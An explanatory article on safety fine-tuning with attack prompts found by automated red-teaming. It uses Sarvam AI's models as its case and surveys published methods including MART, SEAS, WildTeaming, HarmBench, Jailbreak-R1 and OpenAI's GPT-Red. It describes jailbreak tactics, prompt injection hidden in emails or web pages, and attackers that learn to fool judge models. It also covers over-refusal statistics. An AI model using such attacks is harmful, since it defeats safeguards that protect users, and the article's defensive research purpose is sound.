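# Safety fine-tuning on prompts found by automated red-teaming, and how far it covers culturally specific risks

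## What safety fine-tuning on attack prompts is

Safety fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers collect requests that could lead to harm, write the answer the model should give to each, and train the model on the pairs. Some requests are plain questions about dangerous subjects. Others are attacks, whose wording gets the model to give an answer it would normally withhold. Developers can use a program to search for attacks in bulk.

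Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, used this method on two models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, named for their size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, reported their launch on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. By March, anyone could download them under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence (Open Source For You, *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*, 2026). The main account of how the company built them is Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, a long blog post with four sentences on safety training.

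Sarvam AI built a dataset of "both standard and India-specific risk scenarios", using a taxonomy (a sorted list of kinds of harm) and an internal model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The specification was inspired by published "constitutions" from frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such documents, but Sarvam AI does not name the ones it used. The company then added attack prompts "mined through automated red-teaming" to expose failures that are harder to find. Finally, it paired these prompts with policy-aligned completions, the answers its written rules call for, and trained the models on the pairs.

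### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is first pretrained on a large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Sarvam 30B was pretrained on 16 trillion tokens and Sarvam 105B on 12 trillion. The text included code, web pages, mathematics and specialist material, and a substantial share was in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them.

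Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model those habits. The developer gives the model a prompt *x* with an answer *y* and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training uses the same loss whether the answer solves an equation or refuses a request for a weapon. For its general SFT data, Sarvam AI took prompts from open datasets, labelled them by subject, generated more for subjects with too few, and produced all the answers in-house. Sarvam AI's earlier post *Sarvam M* describes a previous model for which the company also chose prompts, by quality and difficulty, and then created completions for them.

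The loss also helps explain why a developer would look for attacks. If the model already refuses a blunt request almost every time, the refusal in the training pair has a high probability, so the loss is close to zero and training on it changes the model very little. A prompt that still gets a harmful answer produces a large loss. Sarvam AI makes a similar point about its general data. It found that most public datasets consist largely of easy, repetitive prompts that limit further learning.

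After SFT, the two models went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The post lists mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use as material for this stage, but no safety data. Many developers add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. Sarvam AI left it out because it can conflict with raising the score. The post therefore describes no measure specifically meant to preserve the safety training during this last stage. The safety training may well have survived anyway, but only testing the finished models could confirm this.

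### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Which requests count as harmful depends on the developer's policy. Nearly every policy treats a request for working malware as harmful, but other cases depend on where the user lives. In many countries it is routine to ask which clinic will tell expectant parents the sex of a fetus. Indian law forbids clinics to disclose it, because disclosure has led to the selective abortion of girls. A model that lacks information about this law would treat the request as a harmless healthcare question. Sarvam AI gives no examples of its India-specific scenarios, so this one is only an illustration.

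A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to fulfil a request it would refuse if asked directly. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story or give the model a role to play, some disguise the key words, and some spread the request over several turns. The underlying request stays the same, but a model can refuse it in one form and fulfil it in another.

Red-teaming is the search for such failures before someone with bad intentions finds them. People bring knowledge and imagination to the search, but they are slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, does the searching. Typically, one model writes a candidate prompt, the target model answers, and a third model, the judge, labels the answer as harmful, safe or refused. The program keeps the prompts that drew harmful answers and often builds new ones from them. Search methods vary a good deal,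 and Sarvam AI doesn't name its method or the model it attacked.

The judge's ratings determine which prompts count as successes and therefore enter the training data. Developers often use a judge again to score the trained model, so a blind spot in the judge can affect both the training data and the test.

### How to score a safety-trained model

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means stopping a program on a computer. The made-up counts below show both rates for a model given 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones.

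| Model | Harmful answers to 200 harmful prompts | ASR | Refusals of 200 harmless prompts | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 90 | 45% | 4 | 2% |
| After safety training | 18 | 9% | 24 | 12% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |

The bottom row shows why both measures are needed. A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so its ASR is zero, but it is useless. In the middle row, the training prevented 72 harmful answers and caused 20 extra refusals of harmless prompts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers were and how often real users send each kind of prompt, neither of which is in the table.

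An average can also hide the failures that matter most for a developer like Sarvam AI. If 20 of the 200 harmful prompts concern risks specific to India, and all 18 harmful answers come from those 20, the overall ASR is still 9%, but the ASR on Indian risks is 90%. A single ASR for a multilingual model can likewise hide failures in other languages if most of the test prompts are in English.

ASR also depends on the number of attempts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Each response is called a rollout. If every harmful prompt had an independent 9% chance of success per rollout, an attacker who sent one prompt ten times would get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Real prompts vary, and some fail every time while others nearly always work, but ASR over one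 attempt and ASR over ten are still different measurements.

The judge can also make mistakes. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a safety-labelling model that could serve as a judge for Indian languages. Its developers used generic, culture-adapted and jailbreak data in 11 languages, similar to Sarvam AI's data, and reported accuracy for each language. In one set of results, accuracy on answers was 87% for English, 79% for Kannada and 78% across all languages. In another set, overall accuracy was 82%.

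Errors of that size can distort an ASR badly. If the judge mislabels one answer in five, whether or not the answer is harmful, it catches about 14 of the trained model's 18 harmful answers in the table and wrongly flags about 36 of the other 182. The measured ASR is then 25%, while the true one is 9%. For the untrained model, the same judge measures 47%, while the true ASR is 45%. The ASR therefore appears to fall by about half when it actually falls to a fifth of its original value. A real judge's errors won't be spread so evenly, and a judge that mostly misses harm in one language would make the model look safer in that language than it is.

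### What Sarvam AI did not publish

Sarvam AI's post gives no ASR, no over-refusal rate and no comparison of the models before and after safety training. Its benchmark tables compare the two models with rivals on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reasoning and tasks that involve tools or web search. Sarvam AI also doesn't give the size of the safety dataset, describe an attack method, or list the dataset's languages or the India-specific risks.

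The company did use a judge model to test Indian-language ability. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, in both native and Roman script, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare its models' answers with those of other models. Gemini 3 judged fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and verbosity. Sarvam 105B won 90% of these comparisons on average and Sarvam 30B won 89%. These are strong results on language quality, but they don't show whether the models refuse what they should, since all 110 prompts fell under general chat, science and engineering, mathematics or coding, and Gemini 3 did not judge safety.

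Even so, the post's conclusion lists "safety and evaluation tailored to India-specific contexts" among the models' defining strengths. The company's other documentation does not supply the missing information. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the model card that accompanies the 105B's downloadable files, reports only ability benchmarks. The company's guide for programmers using the model over the internet, also titled *Sarvam-105B*, lists only one known limitation, which is that reasoning text can use up the space for an answer.

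The blog post is evidence that Sarvam AI followed this method, but not of how well it worked. The lack of results doesn't mean the training failed, since developers leave results out for many reasons and a blog post is not a full technical report. The weights (the trained parameters) are open, so others can measure how well the method worked, and outside testers have run safety tests on Sarvam models.

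Any such test applies to a particular version of a model. Kanchwala reported in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the company released new weights, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026, with improved reasoning, tool use and Indian-language support. According to Sarvam AI's guide, its online service now runs on those weights under the old model name. An ASR measured on the March model may or may not hold for the one users reach today.

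### Three questions about the recipe

Whether the training works on the attacks it used is the easiest of the three questions to check. A developer can train on some of the mined prompts, hold back the rest, and compare the ASR on the held-back prompts before and after training. A large drop shows that the model learned something more general than the exact wording of its training examples. It is weak evidence about attacks of a different kind, because the held-back prompts came from the same search.

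SFT raises the probability of particular answers to particular prompts. The developer has to measure how far the effect spreads to unfamiliar disguises, using attacks that played no part in the training. This matters because people who want harmful answers also try methods that the developer's program didn't, and once a model is public they have plenty of time to look for them.

Safety fine-tuning on attack prompts may not work for harms that the attack program never searched for. In *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes placing harmful prompts in a cultural context and finding that language models, including Meta's Llama 2, produced a lot of harmful text across around 11 cultures. Llama 2 is now an old model, and the finding does not show that Sarvam AI's models have the same weakness. Sarvam AI included India-specific scenarios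 in its dataset, but it does not say whether its automated search also covered them.

Suppose the attack program tries the question about fetal sex, and the target model explains how to find a willing clinic. If the judge doesn't take Indian law into account, it labels the answer safe, the program discards the prompt as a failed attack, and the target model never trains on it.

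## How automated red-teaming finds the prompts

Sarvam AI did not describe its search, but several research groups and companies have published detailed methods, most of which repeat the same few steps.

### The mining loop

1. Choose a kind of harm from a list, and often a style of attack as well.
2. Have an attacker model write candidate prompts, usually from a few seed prompts of the chosen kind.
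3. Send each candidate to the target model, often several times, because its answers vary.
4. Have a judge model score the answers.
5. Discard candidates that are broken, off the subject or nearly identical to others.
6. Keep the prompts that worked, and use them to guide the next batch.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) began each round with 5,000 inputs, each containing three seed prompts of the same type. The attacker wrote five new prompts from each input, and the target answered every new prompt five times. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2, then labeled the resulting 125,000 answers.

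The filtering in step 5 matters because an attacker that gets credit for every harmful answer can earn that credit easily. For example, it can put harmful text into the prompt and ask the target to translate it. The answer is harmful, but the user already had the material. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reject prompts like these in *GPT-Red*, a paper on an attack model that OpenAI trained. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) also discards attacker messages that open with a stock refusal. Many attackers start as ordinary chat models, which may decline to write the attack.

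Methods differ most in step 6. Some reuse successful prompts as new seeds, while others train the attacker on them, so the attacker changes from round to round. A developer can also select prompts by how often they succeed, which affects how much the target learns from them.

### A model that attacks another model

Perez, Huang and colleagues ran an early version of this loop at DeepMind, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They searched for questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also served as the attacker, and the judge was a smaller version of Gopher that they had trained to recognise offensive replies.

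The researchers compared four ways of writing the questions. In the simplest, the attacker continued a list of questions, with no information about the target. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then put five of these questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the rate of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied. Fine-tuning the attacker on the successful questions gave about the same rate, but the questions were less varied.

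The last method was reinforcement learning, which trained the attacker to write questions whose replies received high scores from the judge. After training, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, over ten times the original rate. However, the attacker kept repeating one successful line of questioning, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and added a penalty to limit it. Attackers of this kind typically maximise

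$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where *R* is the reward for a prompt *x* that gets the answer *y*, and the second term measures how far the trained attacker π has moved from its starting point π₀. A larger β preserves more of the original variety and usually costs some success. The 40% figure came from the weakest penalty in the experiment. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

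The program and the human testers still seem to have found different failures. The human testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for any attacker model. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using automated red-teaming in addition to manual testing.

### Retraining both models in turn

Once the target model has trained on the prompts, many of them stop working, and the attacker needs new ones. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta, therefore retrained the attacker and the target in alternation. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter model. The researchers wrote about 2,400 seed prompts by hand, sorted them by type of harm and style of attack, and trained the attacker to turn one prompt into another of the same type and style.

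In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts and the target answered them. Two scoring models then rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's training data. When an answer was both safe and helpful, the prompt and answer went into the target's training data.

On a separate set of test prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 15.4% after one round and 4.8% after four, a reduction of 84.7%. The safety-scoring model that chose the training data also produced these figures. Human raters found a fall from 17.2% to 8.0%, a little over half. The target model became safer, but the improvement was smaller in the human ratings than in the automatic scores.

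The attacker's new prompts also became less effective, drawing unsafe answers about 30% of the time in the first round and 10% in the fourth. By then, Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough training data for another round, and they suggested bringing in other attack methods or human testers. A falling success rate like this may mean that the target has become safer or that the attacker has stopped producing new kinds of attacks.

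The SEAS experiment helps separate these explanations, because Diao and colleagues tested every version of their attacker against every version of their target. They trained both with preference optimisation. Each training pair for the attacker contained a prompt that had worked and one that had failed. Each pair for the target contained a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt, so the target trained on prompts it sometimes got wrong. In MART, the target trained only on prompts it had just answered safely.

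| ASR in SEAS | Initial target | Target after 1 round | Target after 2 rounds | Target after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after 1 round | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after 2 rounds | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after 3 rounds | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final target has an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.1% against the initial attacker but 74% against the final attacker, even though the final attacker had never trained against it. On the fixed SEAS test set, the target's ASR fell from 62.2% to 7.0% over the same three rounds. An ASR therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, and a low one may only mean that the attacker is out of date.

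### Starting from real users, or from a list of harms

A language model that invents its own attacks tends to use a narrow range of tricks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected tricks from people instead. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for messages that a moderation filter had flagged, gave these to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the ones that got harmful answers. This left almost 17,000 prompts, written by users who had not been asked to attack the chatbots.

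The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics (tricks of style, format or framing). GPT-4 then labelled the rest and proposed new tactics. It found about 105,000 uses of a tactic, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. To make a new attack, a program picks several tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or too mild.

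The researchers used this method to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. About 83,000 are jailbreaks and 50,000 are direct harmful requests. The remaining 129,000 are harmless prompts that resemble one or the other, included to limit over-refusal. The jailbreaks use tactics from attacks that had worked, but Jiang and colleagues describe no step that tested each new jailbreak against a target before adding it to the dataset. The jailbreaks are therefore not quite mined prompts in the sense used here.

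*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the range of harms, while WildTeaming widens the range of tactics. Its method, HARM, starts from eight broad categories, such as privacy and crime, and divides them into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 specific descriptors. A program picks a descriptor and one of six question styles, and a language model writes the question. As the set grows, the program favours descriptors that have come up less often, so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. This produced about 128,000 test questions.

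Spreading prompts evenly across risk categories shows gaps that an overall score would hide. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 87 out of 100 for safety overall and 97 on unethical requests, but only 76 on environmental and social ethics and 78 on high-stakes professional advice.

Every target model gets the same questions, which makes results comparable, but the questions aren't tailored to a particular model's weaknesses. HARM therefore adds a second stage, in which an attacker model continues the conversation for up to five turns and adapts to the answers. The attacker's training data included nearly 39,000 conversations from human red-teamers. In further training, it wrote several candidate messages at each turn and learned from whichever drew the least safe answer. After this, it was more likely to move each of the three models it trained against from a safe answer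 to an unsafe one.

### Comparing search methods

For some years, each new attack method came with its own test. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers, and that one overlooked setting, the length allowed for the target's answer, changed ASR by up to 30%. They built HarmBench as a shared test set of 510 harmful requests, 400 text-only and 110 with images. It fixes the answer length and reserves 410 requests for testing, on which neither attackers nor defenders may tune their methods.

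HarmBench also comes with a judge model. Its developers tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), the judge they released agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does. The first large comparison tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well against all of them, and no defence withstood every attack.

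A method with a high ASR on HarmBench can find an attack for most requests. A developer collecting training data needs many different attacks, so Jiang and colleagues added a second measure. They gave each method 30 tries per request and recorded how often it found at least one successful attack, at least two distinct ones, and so on up to five, then averaged the five rates. A method that always found one attack and never a second would score 20%.

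AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from human-written ones, scored 19.4% on this measure against the open model Vicuna, although its ordinary ASR was 89%. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attack based on the target's answers, scored 59.5% with an ASR of 94%. WildTeaming scored 88.1% with an ASR of 93%. Although the three have similar ASRs, AutoDAN would give a developer roughly one attack per request, while WildTeaming would give several.

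### Why a search collapses onto one style

The way many attackers learn helps to explain the loss of variety. In a common form of reinforcement learning called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request. Each attack *i* earns a reward $r_i$, here 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training adjusts its probability according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

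where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The attacker becomes more likely to write attacks with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to write those with a negative one.

Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks in style A, six of which succeed, and eight in style B, four of which succeed. The average reward is 10/16, or 0.625, so each success counts for 0.375 and each failure for −0.625 (before dividing by σ). Style A gets a total of 6 × 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = 1, and style B gets 4 × 0.375 − 4 × 0.625 = −1. Training therefore makes style B rarer in the next group, even though it works half the time, and the process repeats. The target is still vulnerable to style B, but fewer and fewer examples of it reach the training data.

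Tava measured how much variety an attacker's prompts lose during training. In three runs, an attacker with 14 billion parameters trained against a smaller defender and was rewarded only for successful attacks. The defender also trained, on preference pairs that favoured a short refusal over the harmful answer. Tava calculated the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request, then divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means no loss of variety.

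After 12 rounds, the attackers' variety had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times its starting level in the three runs. Meanwhile, their first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two of the runs variety increased at first, to as much as 1.66 times its starting level, so a shorter experiment could have shown an increase. The study is small, with 26 test requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results. Every run used the same reward, so the experiment can't show whether a different one would have prevented the loss of variety.

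### Rewarding variety as well as success

Rewarding the attacker for varied prompts discourages repetition, but random or harmless prompts can also earn that reward. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI observed that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work.

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewarding variety only when an attack succeeds. A failed attack scores 0, while a successful one scores 1 plus up to 1 more, depending on how much it differs from the other attacks in its group. Before this stage, the attacker model is trained on 2,000 examples of known jailbreaks, then trained to write varied attacks that still ask for the intended harmful content. Because successes are rare early in the reward stage and give the model little to learn from, it starts by attacking deliberately weakened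 copies of the target and moves on to stronger ones.

Across eight models on HarmBench, Jailbreak-R1 reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 65%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method, and its attacks were more varied. Without the 2,000 examples, ASR fell to 56% and the attacks became less varied. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge of jailbreaks tends to settle on the first attack that works. The target models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, but the comparison between training methods is still informative.

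In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) handled diversity and effectiveness separately. They first had a language model generate a wide range of attack goals, then trained the attacker to achieve each one, with a separate reward for each goal. The attacker also received its earlier attempts as input and earned a reward for changing its style. The researchers warned that an attacker trained this way can learn to write prompts that the judge wrongly scores as successful. Such prompts would enter the training data as successful attacks even though the target had responded safely.

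Rewards for variety can be unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a penalty for resembling a set of reference attacks slightly reduced success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones. But with some settings, the same penalty made training collapse, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards for differing from past attacks can encourage variety early on but lose their effect as training continues.

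Another option is to define variety in advance. Rainbow Teaming, as *AutoPI* (2026) describes it, lays out a grid with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other, and searches for an attack to fill every cell. An empty cell shows the developer which combination of risk and attack style is missing. Measuring the distance between texts can't reveal these gaps, since two prompts can be worded very differently and rely on the same trick. Google's red-teaming program for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published figures on the program's coverage.

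### GPT-Red and self-play at scale

The largest published effort of this kind is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. It mainly covers prompt injection, which differs from the jailbreaks described so far. Typically, the user makes an ordinary request, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the model reads while handling it, such as an email or a web page. In a more direct form, the attacker uses a chat message to try to override the developer's rules.

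Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders improve together. In each episode, a program selects one of many defender models, a task, and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It can try drafts on the defender and study the responses before submitting a final version. The defender then continues its task from the point where the attack appears.

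The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal within the rules. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. Real attackers can change a web page but not the search tool that retrieves it, so ordinary code and language models check that each attack stays within such limits, and invalid attacks earn nothing.

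Training against many defenders also made the attacks more varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that were strong against different attacks, it had an incentive to look for each one's weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker hadn't just found a method that worked on all of them.

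OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

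Some of that advantage comes from being able to test drafts. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test drafts and much better when it could, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't produce.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. For one set of attacks, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with files and tools. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. On GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, it failed 0.05% of the time.

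Refusal jailbreaks, the kind most relevant to Sarvam AI's safety data, were a secondary task for GPT-Red. In this task, the attacker steers a conversation towards help that the defender should withhold, and a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red had less training on this task, and their main results all concern prompt injection. The defenders also learned from rewards, whereas Sarvam AI used SFT. GPT-Red is therefore strong evidence that a well-funded search can outdo people at finding attacks, but much weaker evidence of how well SFT on those attacks would teach a model to refuse.

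### What the seeds and the taxonomy leave out

All these methods search outwards from a starting point. MART's attacker learned to write prompts of the same type and style as its seeds, so a harm missing from the 2,400 seeds was unlikely to appear later. WildTeaming took its tactics from real users, but GPT-4 wrote the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, which fall within 13 risk categories. HARM's taxonomy is far more detailed, but GPT-4 produced most of it by analogy with an existing list of terms for testing social bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy may not include every malicious intention.

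A bigger search is an inefficient way to make up for a missing category. If one in 100,000 of an attacker's questions were about a particular Indian law, a search of half a million questions, like Perez and colleagues' simplest one, would include about five on that law. If each had the same 3.7% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the search would have about a 17% chance (1 − 0.963⁵) of finding at least one failure. Reinforcement learning would then move the attacker towards whatever else it had found. If the taxonomy had an entry for that law, the program could write 1,000 questions about it, and about 37 would be expected to draw harmful answers.

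HarmBench has a similar limit as a test. Mazeika and colleagues wrote its requests guided by a summary of the usage policies of four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI). They aimed for requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. This standard is sensible for a shared test, but it favours harms that people recognise almost everywhere. The question about which clinic will reveal the sex of a fetus would probably not qualify, so a model could do well on HarmBench and still answer it.

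Even with an India-specific taxonomy, the attacker, like the judge, would need local knowledge. Without it, the attacker could get the law right in every prompt and still write questions that nobody in India would ask. Other researchers have tried to supply this knowledge from fact-checking articles.

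## What the model is taught to answer

Once a search has found a prompt that draws an unsafe answer from the model, the developer has to decide what the model should have answered. Sarvam AI calls its target answers "policy-aligned, safe completions". Two developers with different policies can train on different policy-aligned answers to the same prompt.

### From written rules to a target answer

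*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish their model specifications (specs), but that there is little independent guidance on writing one. Sarvam AI keeps its spec internal. OpenAI's is public and long, so readers can more easily see how its rules lead to particular answers.

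OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and no later message can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Most root rules are prohibitions, for example on behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe or cause direct physical harm. Otherwise, the model should do what developers and users ask, unless the request falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a safe completion (an answer that helps only as far as the rules allow).

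A training set needs one finished answer per prompt. OpenAI assigns each safety prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has its own rules about which outputs are safe. Suppose a prompt found by automated red-teaming asks for a real person's home address as part of a detective story. Whoever writes the target answer has to recognise that the story contains a request for private data and apply the privacy rules. The answer might continue the story with an invented address, or explain that the model won't look up a real one.

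Rules leave many borderline cases open, so OpenAI adds short examples to its Model Spec, usually with one answer that complies and one that doesn't. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it prefers hard prompts near a decision boundary for these examples. It also says that if it just told the model to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what the model should refuse, and the model would make those decisions itself.

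OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value covers both firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or a human reader what to do in a difficult case. This is a serious complaint for safety training because the prompts found by automated red-teaming are mostly difficult cases.

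### Refusing, helping within limits and answering in full

In a flat refusal, the model declines the request and stops. This suits a request for help writing a threatening letter to a neighbour, since most policies would not allow any part of the letter.

A safe completion suits a request that the model can answer in part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks which methods car thieves find most effective. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods, which would help a car owner, but not instructions for stealing a car.

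Some requests only look harmful, and the model should be taught to answer them in full. In one of the spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model complies with the spec if it supplies the plan and violates it if it starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically.

The answer the model is taught to give can also depend on whether the user supplied the harmful material. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version of the rules, which let the model transform restricted material supplied by the user, such as hazardous information, but not sexual content involving minors. Training under those rules would therefore have taught the model to translate a hazardous text in full, but not to write the same text on request.

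The target answer to the question about which Indian clinic will reveal the sex of a fetus depends on what the policy covers and on whether the person writing the answer knows how to apply it. Under a policy that doesn't account for Indian law, the target would be a full answer. Under a policy written for India, it might be a safe completion that explains the law and what prenatal scans are for, without helping the user find a willing clinic. If the user adds that they want to end the pregnancy if the fetus is a girl, the target under the same policy might be a refusal.

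### OpenAI's argument for safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes the model focus on the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can hide, and give too little weight to what the answer contains. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the same figures about igniting material used in fireworks, but worded the question in two ways. o3 answered the version that read like an engineering calculation and refused the blunter one.

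The problem is worst for dual-use requests, such as many questions in biology and computer security, where the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that can only comply or refuse must either turn away students and professionals or risk giving an attacker detailed instructions.

Yuan and colleagues therefore changed the policy as well as the training. For illicit behaviour, they replaced the old criterion, whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, with whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. They then trained the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

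Most of the change came in reinforcement learning, which followed SFT. One judge model scored each answer's safety *s* from 0 to 1, another scored its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward was the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness included pointing the user towards a safe alternative. The made-up scores below show how the product works for a harmful request.

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
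|---|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Useful answer that goes slightly too far | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

In the most controlled test, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the other version's, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

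Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe.

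OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5, whose failures were less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the method.

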